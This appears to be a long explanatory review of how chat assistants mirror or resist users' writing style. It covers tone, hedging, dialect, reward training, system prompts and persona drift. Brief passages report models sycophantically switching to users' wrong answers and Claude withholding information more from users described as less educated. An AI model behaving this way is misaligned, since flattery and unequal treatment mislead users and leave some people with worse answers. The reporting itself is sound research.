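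Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of influence. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly on its own. If a user always suggests the right answer and the model switches to it on 10 questions it would have missed, its score rises to 80. If the user always suggests a wrong answer and the model switches to it on 10 questions it would have got right, its score falls to 60. The model switched equally often in both cases. If some suggestions are right and others wrong, the score might not change. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* therefore separates changes toward correct answers from changes toward incorrect ones.

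A model's hedges are a poor guide to its accuracy unless we know what it hedges about and how often. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured how often models' answers were right when they contained a given expression, such as "probably". Accuracy for the same expression could differ considerably between sets of questions. So a prompt that led a model to write "probably" more often would not necessarily make its answers less reliable or its stated confidence more honest.

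The setting also affects how much a model hedges. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, hedges were most common in replies to prompts that didn't specify a particular setting, so some of the caution in an ordinary reply may be part of the model's default style. None of these experiments directly measures whether a user's "maybe" makes the model write "maybe" more often. Van Koevering and Field counted hedges in GPT-4's replies, but they did so to test whether hedges explained the differences in complexity.

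A cleaner experiment would use two wordings of the same question that give the model no opinion to agree with, such as "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and "I was sort of wondering if maybe I can freeze cooked rice?" Researchers could count the hedges in many replies to each version and check separately whether the advice was correct. If replies to the second version had more hedges but were equally accurate, the model would be mirroring the user's style rather than expressing greater uncertainty about the facts.

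### When wording changes the substance

Tone can change which answer a model chooses, but a ruder prompt doesn't always lower accuracy. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on six subjects. Accuracy was lower with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. Most differences were small, and none was statistically significant for Gemini. In philosophy, the effect was significant for both other models.

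Kumar and Dobariya found that each model's accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points between the best and worst tones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was most accurate after the neutral opening (90.1%), while GPT-4o was most accurate after the rude one (89.0%). Yet in *Mind Your Tone* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a threatening tone. Since the best tone for the same model differed between the two experiments, there is no good reason to be polite or rude to a model for the sake of accuracy.

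The quality of the text in a prompt may matter more than its tone. In 2021, OpenAI reported that Codex, an early model for writing code, wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained flaws. A simple explanation is that files with some bugs tend to contain more of them, so a model trained to predict the next token in such files learns to continue bad code with bad code. The effect may be weaker in current assistants, which also learn from rewards for code that works.

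Irrelevant details in a prompt can also change the content of a reply. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage and found it in 13 models. For example, telling a model that someone likes yellow can make it more likely to say that the person drives a school bus. To measure leakage, researchers check whether a continuation of this prompt is closer in meaning to "yellow" than a continuation of a control prompt that leaves out the detail. If the detail had no influence, the first continuation would be closer about half of the time.

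*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) repeated the measurement on the Qwen2.5 family and found leakage above 50% for every model size and dataset. Larger models tended to leak more than smaller ones, but in most cases the second-largest model leaked the most.

Leakage doesn't require the model to infer anything about the person it is describing. When a prompt says that someone likes yellow, the model might be making a reasonable guess about them, since people who like yellow may differ from other people, and a story that mentions a detail usually has a use for it. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested this explanation by attaching the detail to someone else. In one prompt, Henry likes koalas, and the model has to complete a sentence about Michael's favourite food. The detail still influenced the answer. This could still reflect a habit of ordinary prose, where one paragraph rarely mentions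 two unrelated things. Leakage affects content, so it isn't mirroring in the sense used here, but it shows that a model doesn't reliably ignore irrelevant parts of its context.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) found that models answered less accurately when the user was explicitly described as having less education or weaker English. The drop was largest for users described as having both disadvantages, and Claude also withheld information more often from those described as less educated. This raises the troubling possibility that people get worse answers because of how they write, but the study doesn't show that a spelling mistake or an unusual phrase has the same effect.

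*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared prompts that stated who the user was with prompts that only used a dialect such as Singlish, using more than 24,000 responses from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B on sensitive subjects. With dialect, the models almost never refused, and their answers were closer to the reference texts than with standard American English. Dialect improved the answers on these measures, but the paper treats the lack of refusals as a failure of safety training, because someone writing in dialect may also get harmful content that a model would withhold from others.

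The effect of dialect also depends on what the model has to do. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that models associated text in dialects such as Bavarian with negative adjectives and showed the same bias when making decisions about the speakers. Calling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing text in the dialect did. Van Koevering and Field found the reverse for gender, with an effect from wording but not from names. A model may thus reply to dialect speakers in standard English and still judge them by how they write, which a measure of mirroring would not detect.

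### Direction and strength of the effects

| Feature of the reply | Change in the prompt | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Polite or rude tone | Often longer after polite openings, with exceptions | Weak: the openings also contained instructions |
| Length | Hedged or direct wording | Little change | Moderate: paired requests, but mostly older models |
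| Markdown and lists | Less markdown | Less markdown, according to Anthropic | Very weak: advice without a published test |
| Formality | Formal wording | Somewhat more formal | Moderate: two controlled experiments |
| Informality | Informal wording | Very little change | Fairly strong: paired requests on five commercial chatbots |
| Politeness | More polite wording | No significant change | Moderate: one experiment on professional documents |
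| Spelling | British spelling | Partly British | Fairly strong: same direction in all five chatbots |
| Dialect | African American English | Almost no change | Fairly strong: near zero in all five chatbots, but with artificial requests |
| Dialect | Nigerian Pidgin | Partly in Pidgin | Moderate: same direction in all five chatbots, but very different amounts |
| Hedging | More hedges from the user | Unknown | No direct test |
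| Agreement | A confident claim from the user | More agreement in some experiments | Moderate, but it concerns sycophancy |
| Accuracy | Rude or polite tone | Small and inconsistent | Moderate evidence against any general rule |
| Content | An irrelevant detail | Moves toward the detail | Strong: repeated across several families of models |
| Answer quality | Signs of less education or a dialect | Worse for stated profiles, mixed for dialect | Mixed: the studies measure different outcomes |

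## Why do chat assistants still have a recognisable voice?

Post-training can make one style more likely however the user writes. An assistant trained this way may still become more casual when the user does, but its default is so formal that the change is hard to notice. The default also tends to persist when a user asks the assistant to write like a particular person or to tidy up the user's own prose.

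### How a reward changes the odds of a style

In reward training, the model writes replies, a scoring system gives each reply a number, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The scores often come from a second network that has learned to predict which of two replies people prefer. A widely used version of this training also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this stage. The goal is to maximise

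average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here calculated with natural logarithms, and β sets the cost of moving away from the reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which probabilities give the maximum:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues state the formula for whole texts, but it also holds for the possible replies to a given prompt, with a separate Z for each prompt.

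*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which is short. If we solve the formula for the reward and substitute the result into the first expression, we get

β × log Z − β × KL(new model, optimum)

where the optimum is the distribution in the formula. The new model has no effect on Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The expression is therefore largest when the new model equals the optimum.

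Suppose a reference model answers the question about rice either casually or formally. It replies casually with probability 0.24 after a neutral prompt and 0.77 after a casual one, the same numbers as for the contraction in the earlier example. Suppose also that formal replies earn a higher reward than casual ones, and that the difference is the same after both prompts, with exp(difference / β) equal to 9. Training then divides the odds of a casual reply by 9 after either prompt. After the neutral prompt, the odds fall from 0.316 (0.24/0.76) to 0.035, a probability of 0.03. After the casual prompt, they fall from 3.35 to 0.37, a probability of 0.27.

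The first two rows of this table show the change, and the other two show what happens if the reward depends on the prompt. The odds ratio is the odds of a casual reply after the casual prompt divided by the odds after the neutral prompt.

| Model | Casual reply after neutral prompt | Casual reply after casual prompt | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.24 | 0.77 | 10.6 |
| Formal favoured 9-fold after both prompts | 0.03 | 0.27 | 10.6 |
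| Formal favoured 9-fold after neutral, 95-fold after casual | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Formal favoured 9-fold after neutral, no preference after casual | 0.03 | 0.77 | 95 |

Rewarding formality equally on every prompt makes the model more formal overall, but a casual prompt still multiplies the odds of a casual reply by 10.6. To remove the mirroring, the reward would have to penalise casual replies much more when the user writes casually. If raters prefer casual replies to casual messages, the reward can strengthen the mirroring.

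Mirroring looks much weaker if researchers compare probabilities instead of odds. In the example, the difference between the two prompts falls from 53 percentage points to 24. If the reward favoured formal replies 100-fold, the probabilities would be 0.003 and 0.03, a difference of 3 points. Kou and colleagues compared rates, so a strong preference for standard English after every prompt could produce shifts as small as those they found after informal requests, even if post-training hadn't taught the models to ignore informal writing.

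The same reward can also increase the difference between contexts in how often a model uses a style, if the style is rare and the reward favours it. Suppose a model uses very formal constructions in 2% of replies to ordinary requests and 20% of replies to formal ones. If the reward multiplies the odds of these constructions by nine, the figures rise to 16% and 69%, and the difference grows from 18 points to 54. This might explain why Kou and colleagues found that formal requests had more influence than informal ones, even though assistants already write rather formally. They didn't test this explanation.

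A reward model also learns one average preference from people who often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two early projects in which raters agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons. They add that companies often recruited raters from only one or two parts of the world, and that raters may favour particular varieties of language. If most raters slightly prefer polished prose, training can make the model write that way for everyone, including users who would prefer something else.

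### When the formula does not apply

The formula depends on the penalty. Without it, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring reply every time, which Korbak and colleagues call "distribution collapse". If a formal reply scores even slightly higher than a casual one after every prompt, the model should never reply casually. Reducing β has a similar effect. Halving it in the example squares the preference for formal replies, from 9-fold to 81-fold, and lowers the probabilities of a casual reply to 0.004 and 0.04. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments in translation, summarisation and storytelling in which training for reward made the output less fluent and less varied.

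Real training may also stop well before it reaches the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. Stopping early keeps the two models close, but it doesn't guarantee the odds ratio stays the same. The same weights also have to handle every prompt, so a change learned mainly from neutral prompts could have a larger or smaller effect after casual ones.

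Instruction tuning needs a different analysis because it trains on example replies instead of rewards. The model learns whatever relationship the examples contain between the style of a request and the style of its answer. If the examples answer casual and formal requests in the same style, training pushes the odds ratio toward 1, which directly reduces mirroring.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers, using the same formula as the latent-source account. They argue that after post-training, the speaker's personality hardly depends on the context, so the model always writes in a single "voice". Marks and colleagues similarly propose that post-training refines one Assistant character.

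To test their view of base models, Kang and colleagues had seven pairs of open base and post-trained models write the next human message in conversations from five collections. The post-trained models were told to write as the user. They gave high probability to their own messages but much lower probability to the ones people had written, while the base models gave both about the same probability.

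These results show that post-trained models have a narrower range of styles. This could be because their voice no longer depends on the context, or because training strongly rewarded one style after every prompt. Researchers could test this by comparing the odds ratio in a base model with the ratio in its post-trained version. The ratio should fall toward 1 if the voice no longer depends on the context, and stay about the same if the reward was constant across prompts.

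### Grammar and vocabulary after post-training

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave models a strong cue about which style to use. They split thousands of human texts into pairs of 500-word passages. For each pair, they gave a model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. The texts included news, academic writing, fiction, blogs, speech and film scripts. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

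The comparison used 66 grammatical and rhetorical features from the linguist Douglas Biber. These are some of the largest differences between GPT-4o and the human writers:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She left the room, **slamming the door**." | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "**That he lost** surprised nobody." | 2.6 |
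| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "a **calm and quiet** street" | 1.9 |
| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken." | about 0.5 |

The post-trained Llama models also favoured dense, noun-heavy sentences, while the base versions used most features at close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. Vocabulary showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and in 23% of its texts. Base models had other problems (one repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single text), but they didn't have the same favourite words in every genre.

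The base and post-trained Llama models share the same pretraining, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training. The comparison doesn't show which stage or data caused it, and Reinhart and colleagues note that the companies don't document their tuning well enough to tell.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, found an even clearer difference using software that detects AI writing. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same openings of human-written texts, including news articles, college essays and fiction, and kept only continuations within 20% of the original's length. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as AI-written but only 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero, another detector, flagged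 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

The detectors may be better at recognising the style of assistants, since people encounter far more text from assistants than from base models. Anand and colleagues also removed garbled base-model texts before the comparison, which may have made the rest look more human. But a separate measure that used no detector gave the same order. In all five kinds of writing, human continuations had the longest word-for-word matches with web text from before 2023, followed by base-model continuations and then post-trained ones.

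Post-training also makes models worse at predicting human behaviour outside writing. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on nearly 26 million responses from psychology experiments, such as a participant's decision about whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. Instruction-tuned models predicted the responses worse than their base versions did, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. The effect is small, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These responses have little to do with prose style, so the result is only indirect evidence about voice, but it does make it less likely that newer post-training has solved the problem by accident.

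### Telling models apart by their writing

Chat assistants write similarly enough for detectors to recognise their text as AI-generated, but each model also has its own habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a reply: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. After training on 10,000 replies per model, it correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new replies, compared with 20% for random guessing.

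Layout and length explain only a small part of this. With four smaller open models, the classifier's accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary replies, 93.0% when the prompt asked for one short paragraph, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text without lists or bold type. Shuffling the words of each reply hardly reduced accuracy, so word choice must account for much of the fingerprint. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the replies, perhaps because models also differ in the content of their replies and how much detail they give.

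The fingerprints were also fairly stable across users. The classifier for the four open models learned from replies to UltraChat, a collection of mostly artificial conversations. It correctly identified the source of 92.4% of replies to prompts from WildChat, whose users write in many different ways. If the models had simply taken on each user's style, the classifier should have done much worse.

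A classifier can combine many small differences, so high accuracy doesn't mean that the models sound very different to a human reader. It also doesn't prove that post-training creates all of the fingerprint, because the base versions of the four open models were distinguishable too, with 87.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 96.3% for the post-trained versions, but the base models answered different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%.

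### Imitating a particular person

A user who wants a model to sound like them can paste in samples of their writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with text by 400 ordinary authors. For each text, they gave a model a summary of the content and five other samples by the same author, and asked it to write the text in the author's style. They then used authorship-verification models, which judge whether two texts have the same author, to compare the imitation with the original.

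These are the percentages of Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts that the verification models attributed to the same author as the original:

| Kind of writing | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% | 97% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% |
| Reddit posts | 53% | 66% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% |

The other five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, had similar results when given writing samples, though some did worse on Reddit posts. The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation because the model scored almost as well when it had seen none of the author's writing. The imitation and the original also had the same content, which could make them look like the work of one author. Blogs are a harder test because their writers have more freedom. The verification models were correct about 91% of the time when they compared human blog posts, so the low score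 for imitations probably reflects a real failure to imitate the writer's style.

Samples helped in every category, so the models picked up something from them. But increasing the number from two to ten made little difference. If the models' only problem were too little evidence about the author, more samples should have helped more.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers who wrote in a consistent style. They measured the distance between texts with a neural network trained to recognise authors. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was less than about 0.265 from the reviewer's own writing.

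Most of the models had difficulty with this. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. Tran and colleagues also found that a model can score well on style by repeating the author's words. Most models' imitations formed their own groups, largely separate from the human reviews. An author was easier to imitate when their samples closely resembled each other, but an unusual style made no consistent difference.

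These limits apply to simple prompting. Gupta and Ishihara cite a study in which more elaborate attacks with open models fooled authorship-verification systems in up to 78% of attempts. They also cite studies in which further training on one author's texts worked well. Describing the person in the prompt probably helps less than including samples. When Binz and colleagues added details such as a participant's age, nationality and education, models' predictions of that person's responses hardly improved.

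### How a model can over-converge and still sound like itself

ChatGPT matched its users' function words more than people matched each other in everyday dialogue, yet models struggle to imitate a particular writer. This is because a reply can move toward the user's style and still keep most of the model's own habits, which also explains ChatGPT's low style-matching scores.

For example, a casual prompt makes the model in the second row of the reward table about eight times as likely to reply casually, but it still replies formally 73% of the time. Someone who knows the user's casual messages would rarely mistake the model's replies for the user's. Similarly, a friend who picks up some of your expressions during a conversation can still sound like the same person.

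A person's style also includes much more than function words. Suppose a writer has 20 independent habits, and a model reproduces each one with probability 0.9. It would reproduce all 20 in only about 12% of its texts. An authorship test doesn't need every habit to match, but it can combine small mismatches as evidence. The model's own habits, such as frequent participial clauses, make the mismatch larger.

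### What happens when a model rewrites human text

When a model rewrites a text, it has an unusually complete example of the style it should preserve, because the whole text is in the context window. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or make it clearer. The meaning changed little, but the variance in the complexity of the writing fell by 21 to 50% across the datasets and models.

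Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a 50% fall doesn't mean that half of the differences between writers disappeared. Suppose that each rewrite moves a text the same fraction of the way toward one standard level of complexity. A 21% fall in variance would then mean that texts moved 11% of the way, and a 50% fall would mean that they moved 29%, so most of the original differences would remain. If the model also added random variation, it would have to move texts further toward the standard level to produce the same fall. Either way, the rewritten text depends on both the writer's style and the model's default.

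Sourati and colleagues also found that variance in published stories, local news and research abstracts fell after ChatGPT's release. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because other things changed in the same years and variance in the abstracts was already falling.

Models can change the character of a text even when asked to edit it lightly. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), minimal edits by models reduced pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%. When people revised essays, the frequency of any word class typically changed by less than 5%. Losing pronouns makes an essay less personal, since sentences about what "I" did or saw often become general statements. These changes are consistent with the noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues found, which suggests that a model's default style affects its editing as well as its own writing.

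Models also repeat themselves more than people do. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that they used a smaller vocabulary of words and phrases than human writers. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in its larger collection of model texts and 870 times in the human one. A reader who sees many texts from the same assistant is therefore likely to notice phrases that would seem unremarkable in a single text.

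### How developers let users change the voice

Developers set a default voice but let users change it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". According to iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT* (2025), users can adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm and choose how often it uses headers and lists. Earlier settings offered only broad presets.

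With these controls, users can ask for a style directly instead of hoping that the model will infer it from their messages.

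## How do the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own replies combine over a conversation?

A user's request for a style is only one part of the text a model conditions on. By the tenth turn of a chat, that text includes the developer's system prompt, ten messages from the user and nine of the model's own replies, and these may all differ in style.

### Three effects of a system prompt

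A system prompt can give instructions about style. It is also a piece of writing, so the model may pick up its style as it picks up a user's. And it can describe a situation in which people usually write in a certain way. A bookshop could use any of these effects to make its chatbot more casual:

| Effect | Text of the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Responses should be brief and informal in tone." |
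| Sample of style | "ur helping ppl find books. if we dont have it just tell them" |
| Situation | "You answer text messages from teenagers looking for something to read." |

The instruction is written in formal prose but specifies informal replies, and the description of the situation only identifies who will read them. Only the sample's influence is mirroring, because the sample is casual but contains no request about style.

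Real system prompts usually have all three effects. Anthropic publishes the main ones for its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, they supply information such as the current date and encourage certain behaviours. They don't apply to the API, which other companies' programs use to access the models, so the same model can write differently in Anthropic's app and in someone else's.

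The prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains many instructions about style. The model should be warm, write the way a knowledgeable person talks, keep caveats brief and avoid the word "genuinely". It should also avoid asides between em dashes, but the prompt contains one in a passage about export controls. Counting the em dashes in replies under this prompt, and under a copy with the dashes removed, would show how much the prompt's own punctuation affects the model's.

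The system prompt's style may not affect the replies much. The prompt describes Claude in the third person, like a staff manual, and people who follow a manual don't usually talk like one. For a model that predicts text well, the prompt is therefore little evidence that the assistant will write in the same style, just as a customer's "wheres my parcel lol" is little evidence that the company will reply that way.

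Anthropic advises developers to give the model a role, such as a coding assistant that specialises in Python, and claims that even one sentence describing it affects behaviour and tone. Its guide also recommends explaining the reason for an instruction. For example, a developer who bans ellipses could add that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud. The model might then also avoid tables and web addresses, which the instruction doesn't mention.

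Some system prompt instructions make the style depend on the situation. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) rules out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats because formatting would make them seem more formal. If a user writes a long, sad message in plain paragraphs and gets plain paragraphs back, the cause could be this rule, the emotional subject or the user's own layout.

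The published prompts are also incomplete. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a public history of them. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he describes asking Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt doesn't mention. The reply contained detailed rules for the tool. According to the reply, these rules came from unpublished blocks of text that also cover memory and web search. A model can be wrong about its own context, so this is weaker evidence than a document from Anthropic. Still, a reader who knows the published prompt may not know every instruction behind a reply.

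### Rules about the user's tone

Both of these prompts contain a rule that depends on how the user writes: "Claude never curses unless the person asks or curses a lot themselves". Even then, the model should curse only sparingly. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's *System prompts* had a similar rule that allowed emojis if the user asked for them or had just used one.

With such a rule, a user who swears may get a reply with a swear word in it. This looks like mirroring, but the user's style influenced the reply because the model was following an instruction to take it into account. A model with no tendency to mirror could follow the same rule. The rule could also reduce matching if the model would otherwise swear as much as the user does. A developer could test which of these happens by sending the same messages through the API with and without the rule.

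Other instructions limit how much the model adapts to the user. Under the Opus 5 prompt, the model should not quote or paraphrase the user's message unless asked, because this can seem rude. If the model follows this rule, it will repeat fewer of the user's phrases and score lower on any measure of convergence that counts shared words. Another rule is that the model should not become increasingly submissive when a user is abusive.

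The system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, used to include an instruction to write no comments (notes in the code for human readers) by default. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), it now has a much broader instruction to write code like the code around it and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". Programmers want this because a file in two styles is harder to maintain. Because of this instruction, the style of Claude Code's output is poor evidence of how the model would write without it.

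### Example replies

An example reply in a system prompt probably affects the model's style more than the rest of the prompt does, because it shows what the assistant would write. In one example from the Fable 5.1 prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog, and the reply declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead.

Willison sent Fable 5.1 the parent's request from the example. The model returned the example reply almost word for word, changing "grinding across" to "blazing across" and adding a question about the colours and the child's name. Simple copying could produce this result, since the context already contained the same request followed by an answer. Willison wonders whether the example will also make axolotls slightly more common in unrelated chats. That would be a form of semantic leakage, but his test can't show whether this happens.

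Anthropic advises developers to vary their examples so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. If every example reply opened with the customer's name and ran to three sentences, the model might treat both as requirements. In its article on context engineering, Anthropic also reports that examples of tool use narrow the range of approaches its newest models take. The article gives no figures, and the claim is about tool use, not prose.

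Until recently, developers could also write the opening words of Claude's reply and have the model continue from them. They used this technique, called prefilling, to force a format or skip an introduction. It worked because the model treats words in the assistant's turn as the beginning of its own answer. Claude models from version 4.6 onward no longer accept an unfinished reply at the end of the conversation, though developers can still insert complete assistant messages earlier.

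### Early and late instructions

Text near the end of the context window can have more influence than text near the beginning (a recency effect), or less (a primacy effect). Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions at the end, so Claude Code's prompt repeated some instructions. For newer models, Anthropic removed these repeats and much else, cutting the system prompt by over 80% without a measurable loss on its coding tests, though those tests might not detect a change in tone.

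Anthropic still uses reminders. During a long conversation in its apps, it can attach one to the user's message to help the model keep to its instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends resending a short instruction after each round of tool results, while the API hides the older copies. To correct dense or flowery prose, the guide recommends putting an instruction in a user message rather than the system prompt. These practices suggest that recent text has more influence, but the guide gives no measurements. A user message might also have more influence because it comes from the user rather than because of its position.

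An early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether system prompts lose influence during a conversation by having two chatbots, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other. Within eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 followed their prompts significantly less well. Li and colleagues attributed part of this drift to a decline in the network's attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows.

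Attention weights add up to 1, so any weight given to new tokens leaves less for the old ones. If a head spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of 1,000 tokens would get 83% of the weight in a context of 1,200 tokens, but only 10% in a context of 10,000. A trained head can reduce this dilution by giving a large weight to a few relevant tokens, however many others there are. Post-training can encourage this, which may be why newer models need fewer reminders. The models in the study are several generations old, so we can't assume the eight rounds apply to current ones.

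### Feedback from the model's own replies

Because each reply becomes part of the context, a casual first reply can make a casual second reply more likely, even if the user's next message is neutral.

A toy model shows how this feedback could work. Suppose that each reply has a style score, where 0 is the assistant's default style and 1 is the user's style, and that the score depends on three things with invented weights:

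score = 0.5 × own last reply + 0.3 × user + 0.2 × default

The user stays at 1 and the default at 0. If the "last reply" counts as 0 before the conversation starts, the first reply scores 0.30. The second scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3, or 0.45, the third 0.53 and the fourth 0.56. The score settles when each reply matches the one before it:

s = 0.5s + 0.3, so s = 0.6

Feedback thus doubles the user's influence from 0.3 to 0.6, but it also slows later changes. If the user switched to the default style at this point, the next three replies would score 0.30, 0.15 and 0.08, whereas a model without feedback would change at once. Chance differences also last longer. A reply that happens to score 0.2 too high raises the next one by 0.1 and the one after by 0.05.

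Real conversations don't show the gradual rise, at least in function words. Blevins found no consistent trend over a conversation, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply. The rise in the toy comes from its starting point, which treats a reply that doesn't exist as one in the default style. If the first reply depended only on the user and the default, in the same proportion of 3 to 2, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the score would be 0.6 from the beginning:

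| Version of the toy | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reply counts as 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| First reply uses only user and default | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Same, but later user messages count for less | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the weights after the first reply are 0.5 for the previous reply, 0.1 for the user and 0.4 for the default. These weights are plausible if follow-up messages are often only a few words long. The resulting pattern is closer to what Chen and colleagues found, but they measured one sharp drop after the first reply, while the decline in the toy model is step by step. So neither a flat line nor a falling one in the data rules out feedback.

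The toy model is inaccurate in other ways. It uses only the last reply, whereas a language model can attend to its whole context window. It represents style as a single number, though a language model may match a user's British spelling but not their slang. It keeps the user's style fixed, while real users also adapt to the model. It also assumes that the same model wrote the last reply, but people can switch models in the middle of a chat, and the new model then conditions on its predecessor's habits. The Opus 5 prompt includes a warning that another model may have written earlier messages.

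### Which conversations move a model away from its default persona

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied drift in a model's activations instead of its prose. The researchers used three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, while answering the same 240 questions under five system prompts per role. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies that stayed in character to get vectors for the roles, much like persona vectors.

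They then looked for the direction in which these vectors varied most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, with the default assistant near the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis in a similar way:

axis = average activations of the default assistant − average of the role vectors

Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end of the axis made the model more likely to present itself as someone else. Qwen, for example, claimed a birthplace and years of work experience. A very strong push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. This is causal evidence that the axis affects persona and, at the extreme, style.

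Lu and colleagues measured how the models moved along the axis in conversation, using three other language models to play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects for every pairing of model and simulated user. The models stayed close to the default assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This held for all three models and all three simulated users.

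Models stayed near their default when users asked practical questions or wanted technical explanations or edits, and moved away from it when users disclosed emotions, demanded that the model describe its own experience, or asked for a particular author's voice. A shift along the axis isn't always a fault, since a model that writes in a requested voice is doing what the user asked.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis. They converted each message into a vector representing its meaning and fitted a regression. The message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

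If this also holds for style, the toy's weight of 0.5 on the last reply is too high. But the regression isn't enough to establish this. If a reply depended only on the latest message, plus some random variation, and successive messages were unrelated, the message would explain half as much of the movement as of the position, or about 27 to 38%. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that successive messages resembled each other, as they would in a conversation about one subject. The latest message would then also roughly predict where the previous reply was, making the influences of the message and the previous reply hard to separate.

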